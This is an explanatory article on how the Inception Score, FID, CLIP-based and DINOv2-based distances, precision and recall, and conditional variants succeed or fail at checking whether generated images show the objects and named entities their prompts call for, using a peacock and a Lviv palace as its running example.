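# Object and entity fidelity in generated images: what the Inception Score, FID and CLIPScore miss, and what a better metric would measure

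## What does it mean for an image to contain what its caption names?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt or caption. Many of these models use diffusion, which *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (Yang, Cheung and Ma, 2025) describes in two stages. In training, a program gradually adds noise to real pictures until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise so that it can subtract it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, each guided by numbers computed from the prompt. Nothing in this procedure checks that the finished picture shows what the prompt describes.

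People make more than 3 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's image models alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). No one can inspect that many, and developers would rather not assemble a panel of people each time they want to know whether a new version of a model beats the old one. Human ratings also have other problems. When Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, asked online workers to tell generated pictures from real ones, the results depended on the task's set-up and the workers' motivation, and they changed drastically once the workers got feedback on their mistakes. Public voting sites, where visitors pick the better of two pictures, produce a ranking of models, but Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) argue in *GenOlympiad* that such votes are too expensive and do not diagnose what a model gets wrong. So developers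 want an automatic score, but it is difficult to find one that falls when the picture is wrong.

### Four wrong pictures of a peacock

The prompt "A peacock in front of Bandinelli Palace" comes from *KITTEN* (2024), a benchmark that tests image models on real things with Wikipedia pages. Bandinelli Palace is a late Renaissance townhouse at 2 Market Square in Lviv, Ukraine. A pharmacist built it in 1589, and the Florentine merchant it is named after bought it in 1634.

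A correct picture shows that building with a peacock between it and the viewer. Here are four pictures that go wrong:

- Bandinelli Palace, accurately drawn, with no peacock anywhere.
- A peacock and Bandinelli Palace, but with the bird behind the building.
- A peacock in front of a generic palace that exists nowhere.
- A peacock in front of Korniakt Palace, which is also real, also Renaissance, and stands at number 6 on the same square.

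These pictures fail at different levels. The simplest is *presence*, which is whether every kind of thing in the prompt appears in the picture. *Binding* is whether each thing has the attributes, number and relations that the prompt gives it. A peacock behind the palace is a binding error if the prompt puts it elsewhere, and so is one white peacock where the prompt asks for two blue ones. *Identity* is whether a thing the prompt calls by a proper name is that specific thing in the picture.

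| Picture | Presence | Binding | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandinelli Palace, no peacock | fails | fails, since nothing stands in front | holds |
| Peacock behind Bandinelli Palace | holds | fails | holds |
| Peacock in front of a generic palace | holds | holds | fails |
| Peacock in front of Korniakt Palace | holds | holds | fails |

The first two levels are well established in the research literature. *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hartwig, Engel and colleagues, 2024) separates a picture's general quality, such as its realism and attractiveness, from its compositional quality, or how well it reflects the prompt. Its example is an astronaut floating in the ocean and holding a piña colada with orange decoration. It lists object accuracy, attribute binding, and spatial and non-spatial relations as measures of compositional quality. Any astronaut and any piña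 colada would satisfy that prompt, so identity doesn't matter.

A *named entity* is one specific thing with a proper name, while an *object* is a thing of a general kind, such as a bridge or a peacock. *TextTIGER* (Ozaki, Jinnno et al., 2025) classes "Golden Gate Bridge" as an entity but not "bridge". In practice, benchmarks also count species as entities, although a species has many members. One prompt in *KITTEN* is for the butterfly *Satyrium liparops* at the beach, and some of the models drew the beach correctly but put a completely different insect on it.

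A *lookalike* is a picture of the right kind of thing but not of the entity named. The generic palace and Korniakt Palace are both lookalikes and are equally wrong for scoring purposes, but a person might catch them in different ways. Somebody who knows Lviv can recognize Korniakt Palace, whereas anyone looking at the generic palace can establish only that it isn't the right one, because it doesn't depict a real building. Somebody who has never been to Lviv will probably notice neither error.

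An image can get an entity's identity right without meeting both of the other levels, so the three levels don't form a ladder with identity at the top. The picture without a peacock has the right palace but lacks half of what the prompt names. For the same reason, the human raters in *KITTEN* judge the entity and the rest of the prompt separately, and the model they rated best on the entity did worst on the rest. A single score for "matches the prompt" would hide this difference.

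### Why identity is the hard one

A person can check presence and binding with only the prompt and the picture. Anyone who knows English can look for a peacock and a palace and see whether one is in front of the other. Checking identity takes more, because the prompt gives only the entity's name. Nobody can work out from the words "Bandinelli Palace" how many storeys the building has or what surrounds its windows. The checker needs to know the building already or have a *reference image*, a real photograph of the entity, which the raters in *KITTEN* received.

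Names can also mislead. Ozaki and colleagues give the example of Giant's Castle, which is a mountain in South Africa. An image model that takes the name literally will draw a castle, and a checker that takes it literally will mark the image correct. Bandinelli Palace is a milder case, because it is a townhouse and a model that takes its name literally might draw a grand palace in a park. Such images show the wrong kind of thing as well as the wrong entity, and a score that looks for "a palace" might even rate the invented palace higher than the real building.

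Identity can also be a matter of degree. A generated picture of Bandinelli Palace could get the proportions and stonework right but add a window. Most people would still call it Bandinelli Palace, perhaps while noting the error. With enough such changes it becomes some other townhouse, but there is no obvious point at which this happens. The five-point scale in *KITTEN*, which runs from no similarity to complete faithfulness, allows for these intermediate cases, but a 3 may mean a nearly correct palace to one rater and a good lookalike to another.

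Automatic scores have the same difficulty. According to *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark of world knowledge in image generation, two popular kinds become unreliable when a task requires facts that the prompt does not contain. One kind compares numerical summaries of the image and the text, and the other predicts which images people will like. This is a general claim about existing methods, not a measurement of palaces, but it fits the reasoning above. If the prompt does not describe the entity, comparing the image with the prompt can work only to the extent that the scoring model happens to know the entity.

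This matters in advertising, as Ozaki and colleagues point out, because the customer has a particular thing in mind. A travel company selling weekends in Lviv gains little from an image of a beautiful palace that isn't there. It also matters in news. *Transform and Tell* (Tran, Mathews and Xie, 2020) describes a system for the reverse task, captioning photographs in newspaper articles, and identifies as a central challenge that such images rely on real-world knowledge, "especially about named entities". The same holds for an editor who wants a picture for an existing text. A generated view of Korniakt Palace captioned "Bandinelli Palace" would be a factual error, and a realistic image would make the error more convincing.

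The problem has also become more prominent lately because image models have improved on prompts about a few ordinary objects with given colours, counts and positions. Hu and colleagues report that scores on GenEval, a 2023 benchmark of such prompts, have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. Their own benchmark has 801 prompts in nine groups, chosen to be as hard as possible. The best dedicated image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, satisfied every hard requirement on 23.9 percent of the tasks overall, but on only 10.5 percent of those that call for world knowledge, its lowest result in any group. This suggests that errors of knowledge remain after many of the simpler errors have gone. The evidence about buildings is indirect, since the world-knowledge group concerns things like national flags, current air quality and time differences between countries. Because the prompts were picked for difficulty,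 the results also don't show how often ordinary prompts fail.

### What a score looks at

A *set-level metric* compares or summarises a whole collection of images and gives the collection one score. Hartwig and colleagues call these distribution metrics and say they evaluate a model as a black box, through the distribution of images it produces. A *per-image metric* scores each image separately. If one image in fifty thousand lacks the peacock its caption names, a per-image metric can give that image a low score, while a set-level score can shift only slightly and doesn't show which image caused the shift.

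A metric that scores each image still differs from one that scores only whole collections, even when its scores are averaged. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, average scores over a collection to get a single figure, but each image keeps its own score, so one can still inspect the worst images.

Both per-image and set-level metrics can ignore the prompt. Per-image examples include programs that predict how attractive people will find a picture. The two best-known set-level metrics, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), also ignore it. If someone shuffled a thousand generated pictures among their prompts, so that the peacock ended up beside a prompt about hot and sour soup, neither the Inception Score nor FID would change.

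Scores that do use the prompt need some means of relating words to pixels. Three tools do most of this work.

An *embedding* is the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent a picture or a text. In the version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used, each list has 512 numbers, and the network is trained to make the lists for a picture and its true caption point in similar directions. To check whether a picture fits a text, one computes both lists and measures the angle between them. A single list represents the whole prompt, including the bird, the building, the preposition and the proper name.

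A *detector* is a model that finds objects in a picture, marks each one with a box or an outline, and labels it. For the running example, a program could search the detector's output for a peacock and a building, then compare the positions of their boxes. The labels are normally kinds of things, such as "building", so boxes around Korniakt Palace and Bandinelli Palace would have the same label.

A *judge model* is a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and replies in text, used in place of a human rater. It can answer questions about an image or score it. The judge that Hu and colleagues used agreed with human answers 94.7 percent of the time on easy yes-or-no questions, such as whether a photo shows many dice. They do not let it count objects unaided, because it often gets the number wrong. A judge can also rate how closely a generated image resembles reference images,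 so it is the only one of the three tools that can take in a prompt, a generated image and a photograph of the real palace at once.

The three standard scores were designed for purposes other than checking whether an image contains what its caption names. Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score as an automatic substitute for human raters in comparing generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier family of image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID for the same comparison, and improved on the Inception Score by measuring how similar the generated pictures are to real ones. Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to grade machine-written captions for existing photographs, without the human-written captions that earlier methods needed for comparison.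 Researchers who apply CLIPScore to image generators use the same formula to grade the picture instead of the caption.

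## What does the Inception Score measure?

Inception is a neural network that sorts photographs into classes. It learned to do so from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes such as "goldfish", "school bus" and "palace". For any picture it returns 1,000 probabilities, one for each class, which add up to 1. Salimans and colleagues proposed running this classifier on a generator's pictures and computing a score from the probabilities alone. The calculation goes as follows:

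1. Generate a large set of pictures. Salimans and colleagues used 50,000, because part of the score depends on variety.
2. Run the classifier on each picture x to get its list of probabilities, p(y|x), where y stands for the class.
3. Average the lists over all the pictures. The result, p(y), gives each class's share of the whole set.
4. For each picture, measure how far its own list lies from the average with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum over all classes of p(y|x) × ln[p(y|x) / p(y)]. This is zero if the two lists are the same, and large if the picture's probability sits on classes that are rare in the set.
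5. Average the divergences over all the pictures and take the exponential, which only puts the result on a scale that is easier to compare.

In one line:

IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

Salimans and colleagues wanted the score to be high when the pictures are recognisable and varied. For a recognisable picture, the classifier should put most of its probability on a few classes. A varied generator should produce pictures of many classes, so the average of the classifier's probability lists should be spread out. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) shows that the formula captures exactly these two properties. The logarithm of the score equals the entropy of the average list minus the average entropy of the individual lists, where entropy measures how spread out a list of probabilities is. The score therefore runs from 1 to 1,000 and is, loosely, the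 number of classes into which the pictures cleanly fall.

### Four classes, three generators

Suppose the classifier has only four classes (dog, cat, car and pizza) and a generator gets equal numbers of prompts for each. If the generator draws every prompt correctly and the classifier assigns probability 1 to the correct class each time, the average probability across all the pictures is 1/4 for each class. The divergence for every picture is ln(1 ÷ 1/4) = ln 4, and the score is 4, the highest possible with four classes.

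A second generator draws a cat for "dog", a dog for "cat", a pizza for "car" and a car for "pizza". Every picture is wrong, but each object still appears in a quarter of the pictures and the classifier still gives one class a probability of 1 for each picture, so the score is again 4.

A third generator gets prompts that name two things, half of them "a dog and a cat" and half "a car and a pizza", and draws both things every time. The probabilities for a picture have to add up to 1, so suppose the classifier gives 1/2 to each object. The average is still 1/4 per class, and each picture's divergence is ½ ln(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ ln(½ ÷ ¼) = ln 2, so the score is 2.

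| Generator | Prompts answered correctly | Probabilities for one picture | Average over the set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws the one object named | all | 1 for a single class | 1/4 for each class | 4 |
| Swaps the objects | none | 1 for a single class | 1/4 for each class | 4 |
| Draws both objects named | all | 1/2 for each of two classes | 1/4 for each class | 2 |

So a generator that gets everything right can have half the score of one that gets everything wrong.

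Real generators show something close to this halving. Tham, Kotyan and colleagues (2023), in *The Challenges of Image Generation Models in Generating Multi-Component Images*, wrote prompts by stringing together the names of ImageNet classes and computed the score from 30,000 pictures for each prompt length. The diffusion model Stable Diffusion V2 scored 147.81 when the prompts named one object, 72.76 for two, 35.23 for four and 18.20 for eight. Some objects were missing from the pictures, but far fewer than the drop in score would suggest. When the prompts named two objects, a separate measure that uses CLIP to find the named objects detected 90 percent of them.

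Tham and colleagues interpret the falling scores as a loss of quality and diversity, and they did see twisted and merged objects in the images from longer prompts. That probably explains part of the fall. It doesn't explain the drop from one object to two very well, because FID, where lower is better, barely changed (from 21.03 to 20.85). FID compared the generated images with collages of ImageNet photographs containing the same number of objects. The Inception Score doesn't always halve between one object and two, since another model, DALL-E mini, lost only about a third of its score.

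### The shuffle test

Shuffling the captions doesn't change any score computed from the images alone, so the second generator's perfect score doesn't depend on the details of Inception.

A metric that measures whether images match their prompts should change when the captions are shuffled at random, provided the generator follows its prompts reasonably well. The Inception Score doesn't change, because it is computed from the images alone. This is true with any classifier, including one that recognizes more entities.

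The test is easy to pass because a random shuffle will usually pair an image with a prompt for a different kind of thing, such as a peacock with a prompt for a bus or a pizza. A metric can detect that mismatch and still miss the difference between two palaces on the same square. A stricter test would shuffle images only among prompts that name the same kind of thing, such as palaces.

### A class for palaces, none for Bandinelli Palace

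The 1,000 classes on ImageNet's *browse synsets* page include "peacock", "palace", "castle", "monastery" and "library", but no individual building. The few proper names on the list belong to products, such as the Model T and the iPod. The classifier may well give somewhat different class probabilities for images of Bandinelli Palace and Korniakt Palace, but it can't identify either building because neither has its own class. *APEX* (2026) makes the general point that this kind of evaluation is limited to what the Inception network has learned.

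The arithmetic of the four-class example also applies to "A peacock in front of Bandinelli Palace". Suppose the classifier splits its probability evenly between the two classes whenever a peacock and a palace are both visible, and the whole set of pictures covers the 1,000 classes evenly. Then a correct picture adds ln 500, or about 6.2, to the sum that the score averages. A peacock in front of an invented palace, a peacock in front of Korniakt Palace, and a peacock behind the right building each add the same amount. Bandinelli Palace with no peacock adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Leaving out the peacock therefore raises the score, though in a set of 50,000 pictures one such omission multiplies it by only about 1.00001.

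Using the score on this prompt alone doesn't help either. If all 50,000 pictures show a peacock and a palace, each picture's list of class probabilities is nearly the same as the average, so the score is close to 1 however good the pictures are. A generator that produced assorted animals and vehicles instead would score much higher.

The score also does not measure variety within a class. Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter (2019), in *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis*, point out that a network that produces a single "perfect" picture for each class can score very well. This is a serious gap for named entities, where the image must show a particular member of a class. A generator could produce the same invented façade for every prompt that names a palace without lowering its score.

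Images of real buildings may even score lower than images of invented ones. Barratt and Sharma give a one-dimensional example in which real data come from two overlapping bell curves, one for each class. The generator with the highest possible score puts its output infinitely far out on either side, where the class is never in doubt, and so outscores the real data. In the same way, a classifier may be less certain about the real Bandinelli Palace than about a grander, invented one.

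### High scores for bad pictures

Barratt and Sharma built a practical version of that example. Their program starts from a picture of random coloured dots and picks one ImageNet class. It changes every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for that class, and repeats this 100 times. Then it moves on to the next class, until it has covered all 1,000. The resulting pictures scored 986 out of a possible 1,000. When Barratt and Sharma started from the output of a GAN instead, the score was about 900, and the pictures looked no more natural than before. Real photographs from CIFAR-10, the collection of small pictures on which that GAN was trained, score about 10.

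Salimans and colleagues had warned that optimising the score directly would produce such fooling pictures, and called it a "rough guide" for models trained by some other criterion. Barratt and Sharma think the danger extends to milder uses, such as using the score to choose settings or decide when to stop training. They add that a generator that had memorised suitable training photographs would also score extremely well.

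The Inception Score also depends on the version of the classifier. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with two versions of Inception v3 from different software libraries. The versions were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (77.2 and 77.7 percent), but the scores were 9.74 and 10.85. Barratt and Sharma argue that this 11.5 percent gap is easily large enough to account for a published claim to beat the previous best model.

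The classifier also does badly on pictures unlike those it learned from. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, among them cats, ships and trucks, but Inception's most frequent predictions for it include "milk can" and "fox squirrel". Barratt and Sharma measured the classifier's uncertainty as the average entropy of its lists of class probabilities, where the maximum is about 10 bits. The average was 1.97 bits for ImageNet photographs, 4.66 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 6.51 for random pixels, so by this measure CIFAR-10 photographs were closer to random pixels than to ImageNet photographs. Microscope images of tissue are an extreme case. *Assessment of Conditional Diffusion Model for Synthetic Histopathology Image Generation* (2026) compared a coarse and a fine-tuned generator of such images, and the two got the same Inception Score on each of four datasets, never higher than 1.07.

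Tissue slides are far from what ImageNet covers, but the classifier also has trouble with ordinary photographs. Most ImageNet pictures show one object in the middle. COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs often used to test text-to-image models, has everyday scenes with several objects in various positions. Hinz and colleagues show COCO photographs for which the classifier spreads its probability over many classes, possibly because the picture contains several things or nothing central. They also show photographs of quite different scenes that it puts into one class, which makes a varied set look uniform. Both errors lower the score of good pictures. They calculated a score of 34.88 for real COCO photographs, while the published score of SD-GAN, a 2019 generator, was 35.69. SD-GAN's images are unlikely to be better than real photographs, and in their human study the Inception Score was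 the worst of the metrics at predicting people's judgements. FID uses the same network and has some of the same bias.

### What the score does track

Still, Salimans and colleagues had evidence that the score tracks something people can see. They showed online workers a mixture of half real and half generated CIFAR-10 pictures, and the workers labelled 78.7 percent correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. High-scoring pictures were harder to tell from real ones, as the workers' accuracy fell to 71.4 percent when only the top 1 percent of pictures by Inception Score were kept. Real photographs scored higher than the pictures from any of their models, and generators that had partly collapsed, producing nearly the same picture repeatedly, scored low.

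The Inception Score falls if a generator collapses onto a few classes, but it can stay high if the generator produces repetitive images within each class. *M3-Score* (2026), which evaluates generated medical scans, attributes this to the lack of real images for comparison and concludes that the Inception Score can't reliably detect collapse.

On ImageNet, the Inception Score improves along with other measures of quality. In *Imagine Before You Draw* (2026), one generator's score rose from 34.1 to 95.7 between the 30th and the 100th pass through the training data, while its FID improved from 38.68 to 8.69. In *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026), the score was 40.3 for a naïve version of a training method and 162.5 for an improved version, which also did better on six other measures. ImageNet suits the score because the generator is given one of the 1,000 classes and usually draws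 one central object, which is the kind of picture the classifier was trained on. Even on ImageNet, though, the score doesn't measure whether the generator drew the class it was asked for.

Researchers who work on ImageNet generation still report the Inception Score. *Pixel-Space Diffusion via Observation Operators* (2026) and *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) each generate 50,000 ImageNet pictures and give it alongside FID and three other measures. Recent work on generating pictures from text tends to use other metrics. *Opening the Black Box of Classifier-Free Guidance via Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses FID, a CLIP score and two predictors of human preference. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (November 2026) uses five metrics that it calls conventional, including CLIPScore, two predictors of human preference and a judge model, but not the Inception Score.

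## What does FID measure, and what do better encoders fix?

FID uses the same classifier as the Inception Score, but runs it on real photographs as well as generated pictures. It stops one step earlier, before the class probabilities, where the network describes each picture by 2,048 numbers called features. Heusel and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run a set of real photographs through Inception and record the features of each.
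2. Do the same for 50,000 generated pictures.
3. Summarise each set by the mean of every feature and by a covariance matrix, a table of 2,048 rows and columns that records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.
4. Treat each summary as a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, and measure how far apart the two Gaussians are.

The formula for the last step is:

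FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr( C + C_w − 2(C·C_w)^½ )

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the generated pictures, and m_w and C_w are those of the real ones. The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of means. It grows when the generated pictures have too much or too little of some feature on average. The second term compares the spreads and is zero if the two covariance matrices are equal. (Tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.) A lower FID is better, and 0 means the two sets have the same means and covariances.

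Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and in another test by replacing up to three quarters of them with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or improved. This is good evidence that FID tracks damage to a whole set of pictures. Showing the wrong palace is a different kind of error, because the picture can still be sharp and realistic.

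*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) reports that the real set for text-to-image models is usually 30,000 photographs from COCO. The generator gets the photographs' captions as prompts, so every generated picture has a real counterpart. FID doesn't use this pairing, because step 3 pools each set before the comparison.

### A toy example with one feature

Suppose there is only one feature, which is 1 if a picture contains a dog and 0 if it doesn't. FID then reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If 10 percent of the real photographs contain a dog, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3.

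| Generator | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance from real set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a dog whenever the prompt names one | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Draws as many dogs, but only for the wrong prompts | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Leaves out half the dogs | 0.05 | 0.218 | 0.0025 + 0.0067 ≈ 0.009 |
| Leaves out one dog in 50,000 pictures | 0.09998 | 0.29997 | about 0.000000001 |

The second generator gets a perfect result for the same reason that FID passes over shuffled captions.

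The last row shows why failures on individual prompts barely change the score. The formula squares the differences, so 2,500 missing dogs produce a distance about 8 million times as large as one missing dog does. A single error adds more to the distance when the generator is already far off, but the effect is still small. If a generator already leaves out half the dogs, omitting one more raises its distance by about a tenth of a percent.

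If an encoder had separate features for peacocks and palaces, the covariance matrix would also reflect how often the two appear together. A generator that never drew both in one picture could then get a worse FID, provided the real photographs often contained both. But drawing the wrong palace wouldn't matter unless its features differed from those of the right one and the real set had enough photographs of the right one. COCO probably contains no photographs of the Bandinelli Palace, so a generator that drew it correctly wouldn't improve its FID.

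### The influence of ImageNet classes

Only one layer of the network separates the 2,048 features from the class probabilities. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, therefore suspected that the features describe little besides the classes. They traced which parts of an image affect FID most, using portraits generated by StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on photographs of faces. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, and the areas that affected FID most were typically outside the face, where the classifier had detected an ImageNet class such as seat belt, bow tie or mortarboard.

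They then checked whether FID would fall if the generated pictures merely matched the real ones in such classes. For each of five datasets (faces, cats, cars, places and dogs), they sorted 50,000 real photographs by most likely class, counted the photographs in each class, and picked generated pictures to match those counts. FID fell by 8 to 11 percent.

In a stronger version, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated 250,000 pictures, weighted them to make FID as low as possible, and drew 50,000 according to the weights. This cut FID by 42 to 72 percent (from 5.30 to 1.78 for faces) without changing the generator. Pictures with high weights didn't look clearly better than those with low weights, and both groups contained realistic faces and obvious flaws in about equal proportions. When the distance was recomputed with features from CLIP, which never trained on ImageNet's classes, it fell by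 only 4 to 11 percent. So most of the improvement in FID did not come from better pictures.

This can also happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, a generator trained with the help of an ImageNet classifier, had about the same FID on faces as StyleGAN2, although its faces were visibly more distorted. Its CLIP-based distance was much worse than StyleGAN2's. *BRICS* (2023) reports a similar case, in which Projected GAN had the best FID and Inception Score of the methods compared but the worst CLIP-based distance.

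Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following a single training run, and say that very high values are a fairly reliable sign of failure. FID is less dependable for comparing generators of different designs, though it can still agree with people. Hinz and colleagues found that it ranked five text-to-image models in the same order as their human judges did.

### Too few pictures

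FID also depends on the number of pictures. Even a perfect generator's sample average will differ a little from the real average by chance, and because the formula squares the differences, chance can only raise its FID. In the toy example, a perfect generator would score about 0.0025 on average with 100 pictures, which is over a quarter of the penalty for leaving out half the dogs. With 50,000 pictures, it would score about 0.000005.

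With 2,048 features the effect is much larger. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that the excess is close to K/N, where N is the number of pictures and K is different for each generator. They trained two GANs of identical design separately, and which one had the better FID depended on N. Using the same N for both doesn't solve this, because their values of K still differ. Their remedy is to compute FID for several values of N, plot the results against 1/N, and extend the nearly straight line to 1/N = 0, which corresponds to infinitely many pictures. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that no practical formula can estimate FID from a finite sample without bias, so some such workaround is necessary. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) points out that FID also depends on how the software resizes pictures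 for Inception.

FID needs too many images to be computed for one building at a time, which would otherwise be an obvious way to use it for named entities. Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 images to get a reliable FID for one Stable Diffusion model, and it is very unlikely that anyone has that many different photographs of a townhouse in Lviv.

### CLIP features and CMMD

An encoder is a network that turns an image into an embedding. FID uses Inception as its encoder, and many proposed fixes replace it with a different one. CLIP is an obvious candidate because it was trained on 400 million captioned images, which show a much wider range of things than ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

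Jayasumana and colleagues also replaced the distance formula, because they object to treating the features as Gaussian. To show why, they split a single cloud of points into four clusters and moved them further and further apart, keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance stayed at 0.

Their alternative, CMMD, converts the distance between two images' CLIP embeddings into a similarity between 0 and 1. It adds the average similarity between two real images to the average similarity between two generated images, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a real image and a generated one. If the two sets have the same distribution, the result is zero on average. CMMD has no bias from sample size and gives consistent values even for small sets.

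One test of CMMD used Muse, a text-to-image model that refines a picture in steps, and compared the full model with a copy that stopped early. Across 1,633 prompts, raters preferred the full model's picture in 92.5 percent of comparisons and the other in 6.9 percent. FID was better for the copy that stopped early (18.42 against 21.40), while CMMD was better for the full model (0.721 against 0.951). In another test, Muse's pictures were damaged by replacing a fifth of the codes from which the model assembles them. FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD correctly got worse.

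This is probably due more to the new encoder than to the new formula. The Kernel Inception Distance, an older metric that applies a similar pairwise comparison to Inception features, also gave a better score to the Muse copy that stopped early.

CMMD wouldn't catch the wrong palace, because it compares one whole set of images with another and ignores which picture belongs to which prompt. This is true even though CLIP has seen many place names in captions, so its embeddings may separate Bandinelli Palace from Korniakt Palace better than Inception's features do. The test with human raters doesn't show whether CMMD can detect such errors, since both versions of Muse used the same random seeds to keep the content and the match with the prompt the same. CLIP may also lack the necessary detail for specialised subjects. *M3-Score* reports that CLIP, trained on natural images, misses the fine anatomical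 structures that matter in medical scans.

### DINOv2 features

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest human study behind any of these repairs. It covered 41 generators trained on four datasets, with 100,000 pictures produced by each. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses, each judging whether a single picture, either generated or from the training data, was real. The study rated a generator as more realistic when participants made more errors.

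Diffusion models fooled people most on three of the four datasets, but GANs often had better FIDs. Except on CIFAR-10, the simplest dataset, no common metric computed from Inception features correlated strongly with the participants' errors. Lower variety could have explained the diffusion models' worse FIDs, because FID rewards variety and the participants judged only realism, but Stein and colleagues found that the diffusion models were not less varied. One GAN, GigaGAN, matched the variety of the training data less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet had a better FID.

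Keeping the Fréchet formula but replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, mostly solved the problem. With the same encoder, the Fréchet and kernel distances ranked the generators almost identically, which again suggests that the encoder matters more than the formula.

Stein and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture influence the distance for each encoder. With CLIP these were a few main objects, such as the lips and eyes in a portrait or the bed in a bedroom. With DINOv2 they usually covered the structure of the whole picture as well as the main objects. A distance between two large sets of pictures can't check one picture against one name, even if DINOv2's wider coverage could help tell façades apart. The human study doesn't test identity either, because it asked only whether a picture was a photograph. A convincing picture of Korniakt Palace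 should pass as real even if it shows the wrong building.

More recent work often uses several encoders together. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) notes that the best generators already score better than held-out real photographs on FID alone. It proposes a score that combines six encoders, including Inception, CLIP and DINOv2, and on that score the same generators are still well behind real photographs. Both this paper and *AdvFD* (2026) also use Fréchet distances to train generators. A low distance is weaker evidence of quality if the generator was trained to minimise it.

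Something similar happens when a generator is built on the encoder that scores it. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tests a new sampling method in nine settings, and the method has the best DINOv2 distance in all of them. By CMMD, it is also the best except on SeFi-Image, a generator that works in a space made from DINOv2 features, where two other methods do better. The paper treats CMMD as the more independent measure for that generator.

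### Precision and recall

FID also combines realism and variety in a single number, a problem that changing the encoder doesn't solve. *CADMA* (2026) makes this criticism of CMMD too, and adds that FID is still the dominant benchmark.

In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) measure realism and variety separately. They turn 50,000 real and 50,000 generated pictures into points in a feature space. Around each real point they draw a sphere that reaches its third-nearest real neighbour, and together the spheres mark the region of realistic pictures. Precision is the share of generated pictures inside this region. Recall is the share of real pictures inside the region formed by drawing the same kind of spheres around the generated points.

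In one experiment, two versions of a face generator had almost the same FID, but their precision differed clearly. One made good but less varied faces, while nearly all of the other's faces were broken. On ImageNet, the generator BigGAN had a good FID for lemons and broccoli, but its recall was very low because it missed much of the variety in the real photographs.

Precision can be computed for a single picture by checking whether it falls inside the region, but it couldn't detect that a picture shows the wrong palace. A good picture of Korniakt Palace would lie near photographs of other old buildings and count as realistic, and so would a good picture of an invented palace. Recall would fall if the real set contained many photographs of Bandinelli Palace and the generator never drew anything like it, but it wouldn't identify any wrong picture. Precision isn't a pure measure of realism either,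 since Stein and colleagues found that high precision didn't consistently go with pictures that people mistook for real.

Researchers have proposed several variants, and *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) shows that a number of them are special cases of one general curve. Papers often report many of these metrics together. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026), for example, reports eight, none of which uses a caption: FID, a spatial version of FID, the Inception Score, precision, recall, two related measures called density and coverage, and the DINOv2 distance.

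### Versions that use the class or caption

Some versions of FID account for what the generator was asked to produce. *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (2020) splits FID into two parts. One part compares the average features of the classes, and the other compares real and generated pictures within each class and averages the results.

In the toy example, suppose the two classes are prompts that name a dog and prompts that don't. If every dog appears for the wrong prompts, the distance for the dog prompts is 1, since all the real photographs have a dog and none of the generated pictures do. For the other prompts it is 0.11, because a ninth of the generated pictures have an unwanted dog. The average is 0.56, whereas ordinary FID gives 0.

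This could detect the wrong palace if Bandinelli Palace were its own class and the encoder could tell it from its neighbours. But each class would then need enough real photographs, which brings back the problem of small samples.

Captions don't fall into classes, so other versions use an embedding of the text. *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019) joins the embeddings of each picture and its condition, such as a caption, and computes the Fréchet distance on the joined embeddings. *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance* (2021) defines the average distance between real and generated pictures given the same condition. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) applies the same formula to text-to-image models. The formula adds three terms, which compare the means, how strongly the picture features correlate with the text features,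 and the spread that the text doesn't explain. For the generator that draws every dog for the wrong prompt, the terms are 0, 0.11 and 0.09, so the distance is 0.2.

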